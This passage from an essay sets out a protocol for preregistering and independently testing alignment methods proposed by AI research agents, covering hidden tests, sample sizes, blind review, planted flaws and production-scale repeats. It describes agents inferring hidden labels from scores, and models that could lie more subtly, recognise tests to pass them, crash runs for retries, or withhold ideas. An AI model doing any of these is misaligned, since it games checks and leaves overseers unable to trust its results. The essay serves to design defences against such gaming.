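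Few people seem to preregister evaluations yet. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public records on 635 benchmarks and found no links to preregistrations. The true figure may be above zero, because some developers may register plans privately and the field for the link comes from the researchers' own template. Britain's AI Security Institute does preregister evaluations and, according to Carro and colleagues, says this speeds up its work while maintaining quality.

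The agent can draft the plan, since it knows the method best. But people should choose the outcome and the threshold, in case the agent is scheming, and should ask a hostile reader to look for loopholes. A review of the first plan for *No Task Fails Every Time* led the researchers to settle five choices they had left open.

A developer that worries a public plan would reveal its research can first publish a hash of the plan, a short string that a program computes from the file, and publish the plan itself later. If anybody changes a word of the plan in the meantime, its hash will no longer match the published one. According to a funding pitch on Manifund for a tool of this kind, current adoption is close to zero, though its author has an interest in saying so.

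A hash doesn't stop a developer from registering 50 secret plans and revealing only the one that worked. An outside registry therefore has to count the plans and eventually open all of them.

### Tests that the proposer can't influence

The April agents worked out hidden labels from their scores, so the proposer should not see the test questions or receive repeated scores. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies maintain hidden test sets under controlled access, because models eventually do well on any public set.

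NIST, the US standards agency, already runs a similar voluntary scheme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in which it supplies data that developers aren't meant to train on (Defense One, 2026). The scheme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't test honesty any time soon, but it shows that a government body can hold the tests.

Writing a new test gives stronger protection than hiding an existing one. In August the hidden test for deception was a public benchmark from 2025, and the agents could search the web. An agent that guessed the benchmark could have designed its method around the test without copying any of the questions. If the outside group writes its scenarios after the agent has submitted its method, the agent has no existing test to identify in advance.

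A model from another developer can draft the test scenarios, with people checking them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even writing tests involves judgement, because somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for and what environment might bring them out. Neither the proposer nor a copy of it should make those decisions.

Tests can also become less reliable with reuse. *Putting up Bumpers*, an Anthropic essay on catching misaligned models before they do harm, warns that a developer who repeatedly adjusts its training and reruns the same tests may end up selecting a model that evades them. The essay suggests that a developer with many good and varied tests might do this thousands of times without much damage, but with only two or three tests, a handful of repetitions could be enough to select such a model. *Aegix Pulse* used a stricter rule. Once the researchers had revealed their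 final dataset, they could not tune the system on it and still present it as independent evidence. A confirmatory test of an alignment method should follow the stricter rule, so each test needs new scenarios.

### How many scenarios the test needs

The test should be large enough to detect the effect that the agent claims. Let p₁ be the rate of deceptive answers without the method, p₂ the rate with it, and p̄ their average. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, each of the two models, or arms, needs

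n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.20 and p̄ = 0.25, n is about 293. The 80% is the test's power, the chance that it detects the effect if the claim is true. With 200 scenarios per arm, the average size of the August benchmarks, the power would be about 64%, so the test would miss a real improvement of this size more than a third of the time.

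It would be safer to treat 293 scenarios per arm as a minimum. If the agent's figure is too optimistic and the true rate is 25%, a test of this size has only a 27% chance of detecting the improvement, and the developer would need about 1,250 scenarios per arm. The test's size should depend on the smallest improvement worth having, which people can decide without looking at the agent's results.

The 293 scenarios also have to be independent. A test writer could easily produce 290 questions by writing 29 templates and making ten versions of each with different names and numbers. If answers to questions from the same template have a correlation of 0.2, those 290 questions provide only as much information as about 104 independent ones (290 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). Chen and colleagues allowed for this by counting underlying scenarios instead of variants when they set a minimum size for their benchmarks.

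Giving both models the same scenarios can greatly reduce the number the developer has to write. Suppose the method turns a deceptive answer into an honest one in 15% of scenarios and does the reverse in 5%. The net improvement is still 10 points, but because the test compares the two models on each scenario, it needs only about 155 of them. The developer won't know these percentages in advance, so it may be wiser to write 293 anyway for the extra statistical power.

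These tests measure one trained model, but the claim is about a method. Training the same model again with a different random seed can give a different result. Ning and colleagues found similar variation when whole research projects were repeated. On their two main tasks, fresh agents that began from the same starting point and received real feedback matched the original result in only 9 of 30 and 16 of 30 attempts. The plan should therefore specify several training runs, perhaps five for each arm, with seeds that the tester picks. For a small model, this would take little time at half an hour per run, as in August.

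A fixed program then runs the whole set once and shows nobody the scores until it has finished. If the computer crashes halfway, the attempt still counts against the error budget, unless the plan says otherwise. If it didn't count, an agent that could crash the computer would have a reason to do so to get a second attempt.

### Reading the transcripts

A program can calculate the difference between the arms, but reviewers have to judge which answers were deceptive. They should work from the raw transcripts, shuffled so that they can't tell which model produced each one. The shuffling prevents the kind of selective rejudging that happened in the Tavneos trial.

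Small errors in judging can greatly increase the number of scenarios a test needs. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of deceptive answers and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. A true fall in the rate of deceptive answers from 30% to 20% would then be measured as a fall from 27.5% to 20%, and the test would need about 504 scenarios per arm instead of 293.

The problem is worse if the method changes how easy the lies are to spot. Suppose the model lies as often as before, but more subtly, so that reviewers now miss 45% of its lies. The measured rate is then 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.20, the same as if the method had worked. Testing more scenarios would not reveal the mistake.

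Using reviewers from different sources helps somewhat, although models from different companies share many blind spots. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked the prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in a file before producing any data, then had a Claude model and a GPT model judge every answer independently. But the three models being tested also included a Claude model and a GPT model, so each reviewer judged answers from its own model family. In a test of a method that Claude proposed, at least one reviewer should come from another developer and at least one should be a person.

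People can read every transcript from a confirmatory test. Two arms of 293 scenarios produce 586 transcripts, which would take one person about 49 hours to read at five minutes each. This is another advantage of testing a single candidate, since no one could have read the transcripts of all 1,601 August methods so carefully.

Published AI results are rarely checked independently. Reuel and colleagues found that, for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection, only one party had reported a result. Among the 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same measure, 52% differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Differences in set-up may explain many of these gaps, but outsiders usually can't tell, because 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Access is another obstacle, because a review of this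 kind needs the transcripts themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four levels of audit as the baseline for frontier AI, and that level involves only limited access, according to Fortune (2026).

### Measuring the reviewers with planted flaws

A planted flaw is an error or hostile model that someone inserts deliberately to measure how often reviewers catch them. For the deception method, a separate team could prepare 20 false submissions that look like the real one. One might include a scoring program that silently drops the hardest scenarios, and another a model trained to lie more subtly. The reviewers would know that some submissions contain flaws, but not which ones. They should also get some sound submissions, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

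If they do catch all 20, they could still be missing up to 14% of such flaws at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20), the same calculation as for Anthropic's three saboteurs). They would have to catch 59 out of 59 to bring that limit below 5%. Missing two of the 20 would raise the limit to about 28%. Ning and colleagues use the same formula to put an upper limit on the chance that an agent could have reached a result without doing the experiments. None of their 96 agents did, giving a limit of 4.7% at a stricter 99% confidence.

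The best evidence for planting flaws is Anthropic's audit of its own saboteurs, which exposed an unnoticed fault in the automated summaries. But this was a single exercise, and no developer appears to plant flaws routinely. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a tougher version, in which a team that knows every test tries to build a misaligned model that passes them all.

AI agents could do much of this work, since they are well suited to inventing plausible errors. Carlsmith suggests using automated researchers to test and improve how people evaluate AI research. The proposer and its copies shouldn't help plant flaws for a test of their own method, because they would learn what the reviewers tend to miss.

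### Repeating the result at production scale

A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as one of the April methods did on Claude Sonnet 4. The August methods worked on larger models, but even those were much smaller than the ones companies sell. The developer should therefore repeat the confirmatory test on the model it plans to release before using the deception method in a product.

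Ideally that model wouldn't exist yet when the developer freezes the plan, because anyone can run an existing AI model in private before preregistering. To address this problem, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the analysis and then running it on the first suitable model that any developer releases afterwards.

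The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to say which peer reviews an AI had written, although all the reviews dated from 2020, before such tools were widely available. The researchers looked for set-ups, such as a slanted prompt, that made one model report a false effect, then tried the same set-ups on the next model. The false effect disappeared about 73% of the time on both tasks. When they assumed that an adversary would choose the set-up most likely to carry over, the false effect still disappeared at least 60% of the time. They then preregistered the experiment, and the false effect disappeared in six of seven cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%.

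These were tricks with prompts and settings, so the percentages may not apply to training methods. Under the generation-by-generation plan, the proposer may also help to build the next model and could prepare it to respond well to the method, a risk Thomas and colleagues didn't have to consider. A developer could reduce this risk by also running the test on an open model from another company.

The production test should check for side effects on other kinds of misbehaviour. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, they rejected any training that made one of the ten alignment failures significantly worse or made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested. The plan for the deception method should include both rules.

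### Cost and delay

The small-scale test is fairly cheap. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, a researcher who writes four scenarios an hour could produce 293 for about $11,000. Reading the transcripts once would add about $7,300 at the same hourly rate. The total is close to the $18,000 cost of running the April agents. Four scenarios an hour is a guess, and the total leaves out the planted flaws and the much more expensive work at production scale.

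Delay is a more serious objection, because a developer that waits weeks for each test may fall behind one that doesn't. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for making preregistration compulsory in AI research, concedes that preregistration can lengthen projects and add stress, though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. A laboratory can limit the delay by using the full protocol only for methods it intends to put into a product. In August that would have meant at most ten confirmatory tests for 1,601 methods, and the agents could have kept exploring while people ran the tests.

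### Publishing failures and refusing methods

The registry should publish the result of every confirmatory test on a date set in advance, whether the method passed or failed. If the developer has to remember to publish, the record will have gaps like those on ClinicalTrials.gov.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the test scenarios would spoil them, and publishing a method could help a competitor or somebody with bad intentions. But the registry can publish the planned outcome, the threshold, the result and the number of earlier attempts without describing how the method works. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, advises evaluators to share enough information for others to understand and trust their results. For the confidential parts, the British security think tank RUSI (2026) drew on 39 experts to list the risks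 of each kind of outside access and ways to reduce them. Failures are often the most useful results to share. *Putting up Bumpers* argues that a developer that discovers a cause of misalignment should tell others so they can avoid it.

The last step is to decide what uses to approve the method for. Suppose the original model gives deceptive answers in 88 of 293 scenarios (30%) and the model trained with the new method does so in 64 (22%). The drop is statistically significant (p = 0.02), so the method meets the main condition in its plan. But the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points, so a sensible body might approve the method for further research and ask for a larger test before allowing it in a product.

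That body needs the power to reject a method, and its members shouldn't depend on the developer for their jobs or fees. No outside body has this power over alignment methods today. A developer's own safety board would be a start, though it would face the same pressure to release as everyone else in the company. An AI could summarise the evidence for the board but shouldn't vote.

A developer could also avoid the protocol altogether, for example by calling the method a capability improvement, much as drug companies could send their trials to journals other than *JAMA*. Within one company, software can prevent this. The August evaluator scored only code that its monitor had approved, and a production training system could similarly accept only methods with an approval number.

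Software can't make a developer adopt the protocol. The available guidance is voluntary, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) and the consensus recommendations described in the newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on another voluntary guide, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Trial registration spread in medicine because the leading journals jointly required it, so a joint commitment by the largest AI developers, or a law, would probably achieve more than another guide.

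### What the protocol cannot catch

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could defeat every step. Suppose the method doesn't make the model more honest, but teaches it to recognise one test scenario in three and answer those honestly. Deceptive answers would fall from 30% to 20% in the test and stay at 30% in real use, even if the log, the frozen plan and the reviewers' labels were all accurate. Rejecting methods that make models better at recognising tests offers some protection, but only if the developer can measure that ability, and a scheming model would have a reason to hide it.

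The proxy could also be misleading. A model might stop lying under pressure in short conversations and still deceive its developer during a long, higher-stakes project. Preregistration doesn't help, because it fixes the measure without showing that it is the right one. So Bowkis and colleagues' concern about hard-to-check judgements still applies to whoever decides what the 10-point improvement means.

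Finally, the 14% limit applies only to flaws like the ones the team planted, and a strategic model would look for one the team couldn't think of. *Putting up Bumpers* accepts that a team's failure to get a misaligned model past the tests is only indirect evidence of safety, because models can be misaligned in so many ways. Asking an untrusted model to design some of the flaws would widen the range, but a scheming model would have good reason to withhold its best ideas.
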